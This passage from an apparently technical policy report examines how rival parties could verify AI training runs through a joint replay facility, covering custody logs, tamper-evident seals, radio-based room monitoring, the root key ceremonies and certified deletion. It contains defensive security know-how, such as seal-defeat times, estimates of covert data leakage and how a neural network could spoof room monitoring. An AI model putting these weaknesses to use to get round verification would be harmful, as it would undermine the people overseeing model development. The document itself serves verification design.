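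The cost is harder to accept. Replaying 27 of the 200 segments once takes 13.5 percent of the original run's computing. Using three clusters triples this to about 40 percent, or $1.6 million for a run that cost $4 million. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Shorter segments would reduce the cost but require storing more checkpoints. Three clusters also need three times as many copies, totalling 84 TB for each segment. Cankaya imagines a room as small as three server racks, which suits brief checks of a finished model's answers, but three clusters of 430 chips would need 18 racks at 72 chips per rack.

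Nobody has built the room, and the evidence for its parts is mixed. Aircraft and railway systems have long compared the outputs of redundant computers to catch accidental faults, but not to catch attackers. Cankaya's closest precedent for security is TrustGuard, a research design in which a small checking device holds back a processor's output until the device has verified the work. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the checker, but the design depends on everyone trusting that one device. The room also has practical gaps. A machine has to turn the developer's files into light before the splitters can divide it, and someone has to supply the power and install each side's equipment without giving the other side an opening.

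The largest gap is in replaying training. If the three clusters use different chips, their replayed weights may differ in the last digits. They can still agree on "passed" if each result is well within the tolerance, but a borderline result could cause a dispute even if nobody cheated. Exact replay would avoid this, but Cankaya, who designed the room, has demonstrated it only for inference. One reader of the draft objected that exact replay of training requires every library, chip program and data-loading step to behave identically each time, and that any software update can break this. Cankaya replied that inference is usually repeatable already, and that developers have their own reason to want repeatable training, since it makes training more stable. But in the same discussion, Cankaya recommended starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until the verification of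 training is ready.

### Reviewed code and running code in Britain

Both sides would want to read the software that runs in a joint facility, and they would need to know that the machines run the version they read. Harack and colleagues say Huawei and Microsoft already let governments see source code in tightly controlled rooms. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain shows how difficult it can be to confirm that machines run the code that was inspected.

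Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, opened the centre in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's engineers examined the source code of products used in British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held high-level British security clearances, and the British intelligence agency GCHQ had a say in appointments. After a parliamentary committee criticized the arrangement in 2013 as self-policing, the government set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, which also included other officials and representatives of telephone companies and Huawei. Independent auditors checked each year whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters.

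The company owned the building and employed the inspectors, so the arrangement was not strictly joint control. But it gave experts cleared by a foreign government long-term access to some of the company's most valuable files, without handing the files to that government.

The centre found many security flaws, but it was harder to show that the source code it examined was the code running in the networks. To check this, the engineers had to build an executable program from the reviewed code and compare it with the one Huawei shipped. In 2018, almost eight years after the centre opened, the oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control, partly because this work had exposed weaknesses in Huawei's engineering.

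In 2019 the board reported no material progress. Huawei's build process had poor version control and relied on outdated tools, some of which could produce different output from the same input. In one mobile base station product, the centre found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions that would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, so years of inspection could not preserve the arrangement once outside politics changed.

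A replay has one advantage over the centre's reviews, which is that its result can be compared with the recorded end checkpoint. If the developer supplies the wrong version of its training code, the two will probably not match. The facility's own software for hashing files and comparing weights has no such reference, so both sides should build it separately from the same source code and check that the resulting files are identical. They should also require tools that give repeatable results from the beginning. Huawei had to repair a build process that had grown over many years, and a developer that records its settings only after training would face a similar task.

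### On site, shared or abroad

The parties could put a replay room in each of the developer's data centers, build one site in each of two rival countries for all the developers there, or use a site in a neutral country. Harack and colleagues lean toward the neutral site.

| | Room in each data center | One shared site per country | Site in a neutral country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies outside the developer's premises | None | In transit and at the site | In transit and at the site |
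| Transport per segment | Fiber inside the building | 14 drives, or six hours at 10 gigabits per second | The same, across a border |
| State that could seize the machines | The developer's | The developer's | The neutral one |
| Use of the machines | Idle most of the year | Up to 13 training runs a year | Up to 13 training runs a year |

The last row assumes 27 replays per run at one day each. Three clusters of 430 chips each would cost about $23 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, even when idle. Rooms in ten data centers would cost about $230 million a year, unless the parties accepted smaller and slower machines. Each room would also need its own guards.

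A shared site saves most of this money but needs secure transport. The developer can encrypt the drives and send the keys separately, as Harack and colleagues suggest, so that the files are readable only at the site. Someone who raids the site during a replay could still get a complete model.

The host state can always cut the facility's electricity, refuse visas or take the building by force, even if the other side guards it like an embassy. If the host is the developer's state, it already has legal power over the weights and gains nothing new by seizing them. The inspector has more to lose from a seizure, because its machines may contain secret tests that would show a cheater what to avoid. If two rivals inspect each other under a treaty, however, each has machines on the other's soil, so either could retaliate for a seizure.

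If the facility is in a neutral country, both sides rely on that country to protect their secrets and keep out foreign spies. Harack and colleagues expect the host to gain little diplomatic power, and propose several sites in different countries so that no single host can threaten to shut down all inspections. They also suggest that states could train some models at neutral sites from the start. The files would then not have to be moved for an inspection, but a state that left the agreement could lose the computers it had placed there.

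For two rivals, sites on their own territory seem the more realistic choice. No weights cross a border, and each side's conduct as host affects how the other treats its machines. The bilateral missile treaties of the Cold War worked in much the same way. In a treaty with dozens of members, most could not build or guard a site of their own and would probably have to share one abroad.

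## Custody records and tamper-evident seals

Files, drives and keys change hands wherever a replay takes place. A chain-of-custody record is a log of every holder, transfer and use of a file or device from its creation to its destruction. If a drive disappears or a file turns out to be wrong, both sides can use the log to find out who was responsible for it at the time. Police forces have long kept such records for physical evidence.

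### What each entry contains

The form can be simple. NSRC, which trains network engineers, has a practice script in which participants write their initials and the time next to each step. When they put a laptop in a sealed bag, they also write down the bag's number and the laptop's serial number. A record for replay needs a few more fields:

| Field | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Drive 3 of 7, serial number 4471, with part of an encrypted checkpoint |
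| Hash | 32 bytes, computed from the drive's encrypted content |
| Holder | A named courier who works for the developer |
| Time | March 3, 9:40 to 14:15 |
| Purpose | Delivery to the joint facility for the replay of one segment |
| Seal numbers | Developer's seal 20518, inspector's seal 7734 |
| Witnesses | One named person from each side, with signatures |

Each custody record should give the period during which someone held the item, rather than a single moment, so that the records show exactly one holder at every minute and any gap is obvious. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which governs the internet's most important signing key, similarly requires storage media to be in signed, sealed and numbered bags unless a trusted person is watching them.

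### Linked entries and what they miss

To make later edits visible, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ∘ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ again means joining values end to end. If someone changes entry 12 in a log of 40, its hash changes, and so do the 28 hashes after it. Changing any part of the history therefore changes the latest hash, much as changing any file in a set changes the root of its Merkle tree.

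Even with linked entries, a developer that kept the only copy of the log could change entry 12 and recompute all the later hashes. The developer and the inspector therefore both sign each new hash and keep their own copies of the log. The developer can't forge the inspector's signatures, and if it drops the last few entries, the inspector's copy will be longer. The signatures also prevent a holder from denying later that it received a drive.

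A signature identifies who agreed to an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. Two witnesses who sign for a sealed case are vouching only for the case, since neither has seen what is on the drives. Linking entries by hash also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If a technician copies a drive without logging it, the hash chain will still verify.

People also forget to fill in custody forms. Andrew Appel's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* describes dozens of New Jersey precinct reports on which poll workers were supposed to write the serial numbers of seals. About half the time they did not. Without the number, nobody can later tell whether the seal on a machine is the original one. A custody system should therefore not release an item until the entry is complete.

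### One hand-over from start to finish

Suppose the developer sends one 14 TB checkpoint to a joint facility on seven 2 TB drives. The developer committed to the readable checkpoint during training, so the inspector already has a root hash that covers it.

1. The developer encrypts the checkpoint with a new key and writes it to the drives. This does not reveal any fraud, but it makes the drives worthless to a thief who lacks the key.
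2. The developer hashes the encrypted content of each drive, and both sides sign the seven hashes. They will reveal any later swap or alteration, even of a single bit. The inspector's computer should not read the drives yet, because it could keep the encrypted checkpoint and wait for a chance to get the key.
3. Both sides close the drives in a case, and each attaches its own seal. A damaged or unfamiliar seal would reveal that someone had opened the case on the way, perhaps to copy the drives or hide a device among them.
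4. The developer sends the key separately, with another courier and in another sealed bag. A thief now has to reach both couriers, and a damaged bag would reveal that someone may have read the key.
5. On arrival, both sides compare the seals with photographs from the departure and hash the drives again. This reveals a substitution in transit, and also a developer that logged false hashes. If each drive reads 2 GB per second, hashing all seven in parallel takes about 17 minutes.
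6. One officer from each side unlocks the machine that loads the checkpoint, and neither can do it alone. The machine decrypts the file and compares it with the commitment from training. This reveals a developer that encrypted the wrong file, which the hashes from step 2 cannot do because they cover only the encrypted version. A log entry with one signature would reveal that somebody had worked alone.
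7. After the replay, the officers log every drive that leaves the room and compare the serial numbers with those that came in. A missing number reveals a missing drive.

The key bag should stay closed until step 5 is complete. If the hashes match but a seal is broken, the content is correct but somebody may have copied it. The developer can then destroy the key, encrypt the checkpoint under a new one and send it again, and any stolen copy will stay unreadable. If the key had traveled in the same case, a thief could have copied it too and decrypted the weights. IANA similarly requires the operator to treat its signing key as compromised, and never put it into use, if the chain of custody breaks while copies of the key are on their way to a site.

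The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, lets the operator of a nuclear site attach seals or remove them, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. The same rule would suit replay, since a developer that did both could replace a broken seal and log the new seal's number as the original.

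None of these seven steps would reveal a copy that a rigged component made inside the loading machine. Both officers could watch the whole replay and sign a truthful log without noticing the copy.

### Why a stolen file is not missing

Nuclear inspectors have a method that developers might wish to borrow. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and how IAEA inspectors then check these accounts with measurements and surveillance on site. The bookkeeping resembles a shop's stocktaking:

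expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg at the end. If inspectors find 1,040 kg, the plant has to explain whether the 10 kg difference comes from uranium stuck in its pipes, measurement error or theft.

This works because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. In 2018 the system covered 212,814 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb, and the IAEA had 24,800 seals in place. Its inspectors made 3,011 visits that year, up from 2,843 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

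Stocktaking cannot reveal that someone has copied a checkpoint, because copying leaves the original in place. An unbroken chain of matching hashes therefore proves that nobody changed the file, but cannot show whether anyone copied it.

Inspectors can, however, count the drives, servers and chips that hold the file, which is why Baker focuses on verifying chips rather than files under an AI treaty. At a joint facility, the two sides could list every device that might store data and count them again before anything leaves. But a drive large enough to store a finished model fits in a pocket and gives off no radiation, so the count is useful only in a room where guards control what enters and leaves.

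A custody record covers only the copies that people declare, so it can miss secret ones. Even uranium monitoring has had this weakness. Baker reports that an earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The strongest system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and the one for the ban on new nuclear powers gives inspectors much more scope to investigate suspicious sites.

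### How seals did in tests

Hashes can't show that a file stayed secret, so custody also requires tamper-evident seals. A seal protects secrecy only indirectly, by showing that nobody reached the readable data behind it. It doesn't resist intruders like a lock or raise an alarm, so it is useful only if an intruder can't open it without the next inspector noticing.

The best-known seal tests come from Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seals with computers and storage media in mind, and Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, assessed 198 more. By the time of Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), the group had examined 244 designs closely. Half of them were used for critical, high-security purposes, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear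 safeguards.

The group defeated all of them, meaning it got past each seal without leaving signs that an ordinary inspection would catch. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds and the mean was 1.4 minutes. No design lasted much longer than half an hour. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5 for the first attempt on a design and five cents for each one after that. An extra dollar in the price of a seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. Electronic seals did not do substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed visible damage.

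These results are 20 years old and come from practiced specialists, though a hostile intelligence service would have specialists too. Johnston writes that about 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Most often, the remedy was to change how people attached and checked the seal. For example, few inspectors had a genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking. A simple seal used carefully can therefore be better than a sophisticated one used badly.

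Appel reached a similar view after working as an expert in a court case about New Jersey's voting machines. When the judge asked how the state would protect the machines, the state responded with more seals. Appel's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* reports that it added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap to the existing plastic strap for the November 2008 election. Johnston's group had already found all of these types easy to defeat. In the abstract of his case study, reproduced in Schneier's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), Appel writes that the effectiveness of seals depends on the procedures for attaching and inspecting them.

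*Why seals can't secure elections* (Appel, 2011) argues that these procedures must be open to debate and that witnesses from every party need training to recognize tampering with the particular seals in use. Appel doubted that this was practical for elections and knew of no place that had tried it. It is more practical for replay, where there are perhaps a few dozen cases a year and both sides can afford trained staff.

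Johnston's group also designed prototype seals that store a secret number and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of a break-in until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to remove that evidence. With these seals, the intruder would have to restore the erased number. A guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right if the number is two bytes long, and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance if it is four. Inspectors must also report the number to headquarters, which shows that they checked the seal. In a custody record, the number could go in the field that New Jersey's poll workers left blank. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. The evidence for these seals comes from the group that invented them.

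The IAEA has been replacing the metal seal it has used since the 1960s, a copper and brass capsule that closes a loop of wire around the protected item and has unique marks on the inside. Inspectors cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters in Vienna for verification. IAEA (2022) describes the new seal, which is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, has a unique pattern etched into its surface, and needs no tools, battery or maintenance. Inspectors can check it on site with a special reader, which automatically records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to begin wider use in 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals.

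On-site checking matters for replay because both sides need to know whether the case is intact before the developer releases the key. With the old seal, they would have had to wait for an answer from Vienna. No public results show whether the new seal would survive a test like Johnston's.

Even a perfect seal reveals a theft only after it has happened. Someone who steals uranium still has to build a bomb, so discovering the theft within weeks may be soon enough, but stolen weights can be used the same day. Random checks work well against a developer that has falsified a tenth of its segments, but they don't help much against a thief, who needs to open only one case. Cankaya therefore treats seals as one layer of protection and relies mainly on guards, cameras and random inspections. Another reason Cankaya gives is that an attacker can practice in secret on replicas of the equipment.

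### Listening to a closed room

Another way to protect drives is to monitor the whole room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for stored nuclear warheads, which inspectors would like to check without visiting the bunker or putting a camera in it. The paper also lists data centers as a possible use.

The method relies on the way radio waves bounce off walls and objects. An inspector visits once and installs two antennas and a set of motorized mirrors. For each position of the mirrors, the waves travelling between the antennas form a pattern that depends on everything in the room. Once the room is sealed, the inspector records the patterns for a secret list of random mirror positions. Later, the inspector sends the host one position from the list at a time, and the host must turn the mirrors and return the pattern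 within seconds. If anything in the room has moved, the returned pattern will not match the recorded one.

Tobisch and colleagues tested this in a 6-meter steel container holding empty steel drums. They used 20 mirrors with 200 positions each and measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Patterns for the same mirror position stayed similar over four weeks, while patterns for different positions were clearly different. Moving a drum by about 1 millimeter changed the pattern by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation. Moving it 7.5 millimeters had as much effect as removing it.

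There are too many possible answers for the host to cheat by recording them all in advance. Neighboring mirror positions give similar patterns, so only about eight of each mirror's 200 positions are distinct, but 20 mirrors still allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. A neural network is a greater danger, because it could learn to predict the answers from examples. With a million examples, the best network could not fool the inspector when 16 to 20 mirrors were in use. From the trend, Tobisch and colleagues estimate that 11 million examples would be enough to break the 20-mirror system, and the host could collect them in about eight weeks.

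Eight weeks would be long enough for a reserve copy during a short dispute, but not for an archive that must be kept for years. If the required number of examples keeps growing as it did between 16 and 20 mirrors, about 28 mirrors would last a year, with no margin for better networks. The inspector's own work is manageable, since asking one question a minute for a year requires about 526,000 recorded answers, which take 58 hours to collect at 0.4 seconds each.

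The method suits a closet of sealed drives much better than a replay cluster, where fans spin and people move around. The drives must also be unplugged, because someone could copy data over a cable without anything in the room moving. For the machines themselves, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) describes related work by Tobisch and others that uses two simple antennas to detect tampering with the hardware of a device such as a card reader.

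### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The closest working example of such custody protects a single key, the root key of the internet's naming system. When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check a digital signature on the answer, and these signatures all trace back to the root key. Anyone who stole it could sign false answers for any website. An affiliate of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in special devices at two locations in the United States and uses it about four times a year, at events called ceremonies.

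Under IANA's policy, the devices work only if three of seven officers insert their cards, and those officers must stay in the room while a device is active. The officers come from separate organizations with no ties to the operator. The policy publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so security depends only on the cards, the safes and the people. Another seven people hold shares of a backup key for emergencies, and five shares are needed to use it. Each of these people must prove once a year that they still have their share, a precaution that might have saved the IACR's election.

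Staff in trusted roles carry cards or devices with copies of the root key in signed and sealed bags, and the operator may not use a new key until every copy has arrived. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025) requires a log entry each time anyone creates, copies, activates, uses or destroys a key, and each time anyone tries to enter the site, successfully or not. After each ceremony, staff seal the video, the signed script and a witness's statement in a bag, and a duplicate set in another bag kept elsewhere. Anyone who opens a bag later must sign a sheet stored with it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit and Accountability Policy* requires at least two people in different roles to review the logs and check them for tampering.

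Outsiders can check much of this. The operator streams the ceremonies live and admits a few observers, as announced for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). For the August 2026 ceremony in California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, an annotated copy showing what happened, recordings from three cameras, the logs of the computer and the key device, and the hash of the computer's software. It also includes a certificate for the destruction of critical parts of two old devices. The page for the April ceremony in Virginia, *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), has the same kinds of records.

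A replay facility could copy most of these procedures, although no developer would broadcast a replay live. The workload would be heavier than IANA's. Each training run would involve 27 hand-overs, and if each took the four hours IANA plans for a ceremony, the total would be 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

A key ceremony and a replay differ most in what has to leave the safe. A device can sign with the root key, a 2,048-bit RSA key, without revealing it to the computer outside, but a replay has to load the whole checkpoint in readable form. The officers at a key ceremony also share an interest in a working internet, while the two officers at a replay may work for rival states.

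The root key can also be replaced. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reports that a new key took over as planned on October 11, 2026, and that the old one is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027. If a thief copied the root key, the operator could switch to another and tell the world to stop accepting the old one, but a developer has no way to revoke a copied model.

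## What can count as evidence that a copy is gone

A developer cannot revoke a stolen model, so after each replay it will want evidence that the inspection copy is gone. This reverses the usual roles. Until the verdict, the developer has to convince the inspector, but afterwards the inspector, or whoever runs the replay site, has to convince the developer. When the inspector reports that the files are gone, that could mean any of four things:

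| Claim | What supports it | What may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted the file | The computer no longer lists it | The file's content, on the same disk |
| A drive is unreadable | Witnesses watched it melt | Copies on other drives |
| A machine no longer holds the data | Erasure of every part that can store data | Copies that left the machine earlier |
| No copy exists anywhere | Erasure of all known devices, and evidence that nothing left them | Any copy that left unnoticed |

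Deleting a file is the weakest evidence that a copy is gone, because an operating system usually removes only its own reference to the file. The content stays on the disk, where a recovery tool can find it, as Li and Ni (2023) explain in *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage*. The developer wants proof that no copy exists anywhere, which the inspector cannot provide.

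### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Suppose an honest inspector deletes a checkpoint and then answers whatever questions the developer asks. A dishonest inspector can first copy the checkpoint to a spare drive, put the drive in a cupboard, and then do exactly what the honest one would do. The developer receives the same answers in both cases, so for any test it might devise

P(pass | copy kept) = P(pass | no copy kept)

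If honest inspectors pass the test 99 percent of the time, dishonest ones do too, so the developer learns nothing from a pass. A developer that thought there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden copy before the test should still think so afterwards.

Cryptographers treat it as a basic fact that copying ordinary data is undetectable. A server therefore cannot prove by ordinary means that it kept no secret backup, as Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) write in *Proving Erasure*. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast an encrypted message with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up its contents, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy.

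The same is true of very short secrets. In *Bitcoin Covenants*, Swambo, Hommel and colleagues (2020) propose restricting how people can spend bitcoins by signing a transaction in advance and then deleting the signing key. They concede that one party generally cannot prove to another that it has deleted a key. They suggest giving a key to everyone who needs to be sure and requiring all the keys for any new signature, so that each participant has to trust only their own deletion.

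The argument assumes that copying leaves no trace, that the dishonest inspector has somewhere to hide the copy, and that the developer sees only the inspector's answers. Quantum physics can make the first assumption false in special cases. Challenge protocols for erasure are meant to make the second false by filling all of a machine's memory. The third is false if the developer's own staff watch the devices and the doors, so the best practical evidence combines the erasure of every known device with evidence that nothing left the site.

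The evidence that no copy of the weights left does not have to be perfect. A hidden transmitter in the replay room sending 1 megabit per second would leak about 11 GB over a day-long replay, or half a percent of the trillion-weight model's 2 TB. An ordinary 10-gigabit network connection would carry the entire model in 27 minutes, and a pocket-sized drive could carry it in one trip. Guards and cable checks therefore do more to protect the weights than efforts to block every faint signal. But a faint signal could still leak code, encryption keys and samples of the data, which fit easily in 11 GB.

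### The quantum exception

Quantum encryption with certified deletion lets a holder prove that it has given up a message. It relies on a property that a single photon can illustrate.

A photon can carry one bit in its polarization, the direction its light wave vibrates. The sender can use an upright code, in which horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1, or a diagonal code, in which the two diagonal directions mean 0 and 1. A receiver who measures with the matching setting gets the right bit. With the other setting, the result is random and the measurement destroys the original bit. The receiver can't make a spare copy and try both settings, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

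Suppose the developer sends one photon and keeps the choice of code secret. To delete the bit, the holder measures the photon with the diagonal setting and reports the result. If the photon carried a message bit in the upright code, the measurement destroys that bit. Photons in the diagonal code are traps, for which the report must match the developer's notes. A holder who had secretly read a trap with the upright setting would have destroyed its value and would have only a 50 percent chance of guessing it. With 20 traps, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million.

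Mixing traps with message bits is the scheme that Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe, and they also show its weakness. A holder who reads only one of the photons passes with probability

1 − n ÷ 2(n + m)

where n is the number of traps and m the number of message bits. With 100 traps and 1,000 message bits, this is about 95 percent, so small thefts usually go unnoticed. Broadbent and Islam close this gap by scrambling the message with a hash of many photon values at once, so that knowing a few of them reveals practically nothing. They prove that a holder whose certificate the sender accepts can't recover the message even if the decryption key leaks later, however much computing power the holder has. The certificate itself is ordinary data that the holder could send by email.

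The equipment is fairly simple, since honest parties only have to prepare and measure single qubits (quantum bits, such as these photons). Storing the qubits is harder, because the holder has to preserve their states until it reads or deletes the message. The scheme also requires a new secret key for every message, at least as long as the message itself, according to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026). To send a 14 TB checkpoint, the developer would need a key of at least 14 TB.

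Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) presents versions with reusable public keys, and one that needs only ordinary communication between the parties but whose security rests on unproven mathematical assumptions. A developer could also encrypt the checkpoint with an ordinary cipher and use the quantum scheme only for the cipher's 32-byte key. This would take far fewer photons, but the protection would last only until someone broke the cipher.

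None of this helps with a copy that someone has used in a replay. In a footnote, Broadbent and Islam explain that the holder must produce the certificate before it receives the key. A holder with both the encrypted message and the key could read the message without disturbing the quantum state, and then still produce a valid certificate. A replay needs the key first, because a chip needs a weight's decrypted value to multiply by it. The decrypted weight is then in ordinary memory, where anyone with access can copy it without leaving a trace.

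Broadbent and Islam suggest that future schemes might allow some computation on data that stay encrypted, but such computation is far too slow today for training at this scale. Certified deletion would realistically be useful only for files that nobody has opened, such as the segments in an escrow deposit that the random draw never selected.

### Wiping and destroying drives

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, known as SP 800-88, are the main American guidance on erasing storage devices. The current edition, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced the one from 2014. They define sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and distinguish three levels:

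| Level | Protects against | Typical method | Drive reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Recovery through the drive's normal connection | Overwriting the space that users can reach | Yes |
| Purge | Advanced laboratory techniques | The drive's built-in erase command, or destroying its encryption key | Usually |
| Destroy | Advanced laboratory techniques | Melting or burning | No |

Even the highest level concerns only the device in question. A melted drive is excellent evidence that the copy on that drive is gone, but it doesn't show whether other drives still hold copies.

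Overwriting was once a reasonable way to wipe a drive, and some procedures called for dozens of passes. The new edition advises against repeated passes because they add very little protection, and recommends a stronger method instead. Overwriting is least reliable on flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives. Flash can't replace data in place, so the drive writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old one as invalid. It also moves data around to spread the wear evenly. *Security of IoT Device* (Ahn and Lee, 2022) explains that this leaves old data in blocks that the user can't reach but someone who controls the drive's internal software can. An operating system can tell the drive which data it has deleted, but the drive may postpone erasing it because each erasure wears the memory.

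The hidden space can be large. In the July 2025 draft of the guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory that shows the user only 900 GB. At that ratio, the 14 drives that hold one segment of the trillion-weight model would have almost 4 TB of hidden space that overwriting might not reach.

A drive's built-in erase command can reach this space, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly, and a rigged drive could report success without erasing anything. Ahn and Lee propose checking the old blocks directly, by comparing what is left in a block with the original data, bit by bit. Their test counts the data as deleted only if there are too many differences for the drive's error correction to repair. The developer still has the original data and could supply it for such a test, but it would also have to trust whatever reads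 the blocks.

NIST's guidelines distinguish verification, which checks that the erasure process finished without errors, from validation, which checks that it made the data unrecoverable. A certificate of erasure can easily blur this distinction. A technician can run a demagnetizing machine perfectly on a solid-state drive and leave all the data intact, because flash memory does not store data magnetically. The guidelines require reading back samples from the drive afterwards only if the organization demands it. They refer readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883 or to US National Security Agency specifications for the technical details of each method.

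This is sensible advice for an organization that wants its own data gone. But an inspector might secretly want to keep the data, and a dishonest inspector's own software would show the same completion message as an honest inspector's.

Physical destruction has the advantage that both sides can watch it. But storage has become so dense that shredded pieces can still hold a lot of data, so the guidelines advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data. Flash chips now hold roughly 20 gigabits per square millimeter, so a fragment 2 mm on each side could contain about 10 GB. Reading that fragment would be very difficult, but melting or burning the drive makes recovery impossible.

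Destroying the drives is affordable. The 27 replays of one training run would use 378 drives, which cost about $34,000, or less than 1 percent of the $4 million run. Before each drive goes into the furnace, both sides can check its serial number and seals and hash its encrypted content again, so the developer knows it is the drive it sent. The replay site should use drives that have no other purpose, since other data could be left behind on a shared drive.

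Destroying the computers would be much more expensive. At around $25,000 per chip, the replay cluster's 430 chips cost more than $10 million. Nobody will destroy them after every inspection, so the developer needs some other reason to believe that the chips no longer hold the weights.

### Memory after the power is cut

A replay cluster without disks keeps the files in working memory, which gradually loses its contents after the power goes off. Each bit is stored as a small electric charge that drains away once the machine stops refreshing it, so an attacker who acts quickly may be able to read what is left.

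The firmware company 3mdeb measured how long data remain in two current types of memory, DDR4 and DDR5, after a computer turns off. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* reports that useful data were unlikely to survive for 10 seconds at room temperature in most modules, but one module required a two-minute wait. The results were practically the same whether the computer shut down normally or lost power suddenly.

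These results don't transfer directly to a replay cluster. Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which 3mdeb could not test properly because the computer overwrites it at startup. That overwriting does not protect the data if someone moves the modules to a machine that skips it. 3mdeb also did not test the high-speed memory attached to AI chips. Cooling slows the loss of charge, so an attacker who chills the memory would have more time than 3mdeb measured.

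The obvious precaution is to wait longer. Both sides could cut the power and guard the closed room for an hour, which is hundreds of times longer than most of the tested modules needed. Losing the use of 430 chips for that hour costs $860. Someone should first run the same test on the chips that the site uses.

Leaving a server switched off does not erase parts that keep data without power. Servers contain many of these besides disks, including the chips that store startup software on circuit boards and network cards. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest asking the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", a list of the parts in a product that keep data. Most of the legitimate parts are far too small to hold a model, but the list would not include a secretly added memory chip. The developer also can't tell from a switched-off machine whether it sent the data elsewhere while running.

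### Destroying the key

If the data on a drive are encrypted, destroying the key makes them unreadable in a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Unlike any other method, it also works on copies that nobody knows about, such as one a courier made in secret, as long as they are encrypted with the same key.

This works only if the data were encrypted before they reached the drive, because an earlier readable version may survive in the hidden blocks. The cipher must also be strong. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports in its summary of the new edition that NIST asks for a strength of at least 128 bits. Every copy of the key must be gone too. The guidelines warn against relying on this method when someone has backed up the key or placed it in escrow, unless the organization knows exactly how and where those copies were kept.

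That last condition conflicts with the purpose of an escrow deposit, which is to make sure that a key survives. Suppose any three of five trustees can rebuild a key. At least three of them have to destroy their shares to make the deposit unreadable, because if only two did, the other three could still rebuild the key. In general, if any k of n trustees can rebuild the key, n − k + 1 of them must destroy their shares, and the developer can't check that they did. The same number could block an inspection by refusing to cooperate.

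The developer can avoid this problem by following the approach of Swambo and colleagues. If opening a file requires a key share that only the developer holds, the developer can destroy that share itself and doesn't have to trust anyone else's report of deletion. For an escrow deposit, this would let the developer veto inspections. The approach better suits the drives that carry files to a replay, since the developer has already agreed to that inspection. But once the replay machine has combined the shares, it has the whole key and the readable weights. Destroying the developer's share then covers the drives and any stolen copies of them, but not the machine.

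Li and Ni use special hardware to try to avoid the need for trust. In their design for cloud storage, the key to a customer's encrypted file exists only inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and the provider deletes the file by destroying that area. The customer can use random samples to check that the provider encrypted the file. The provider also pays a deposit, which it forfeits if the customer can show that the encrypted file has leaked.

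The scheme assumes that the provider is rational and that the processor works as advertised. Rival states are unlikely to agree on such a processor. The penalty is also easy to avoid. It applies only if the encrypted version is discovered, so a thief who took the decrypted weights and ran them privately would never trigger it.

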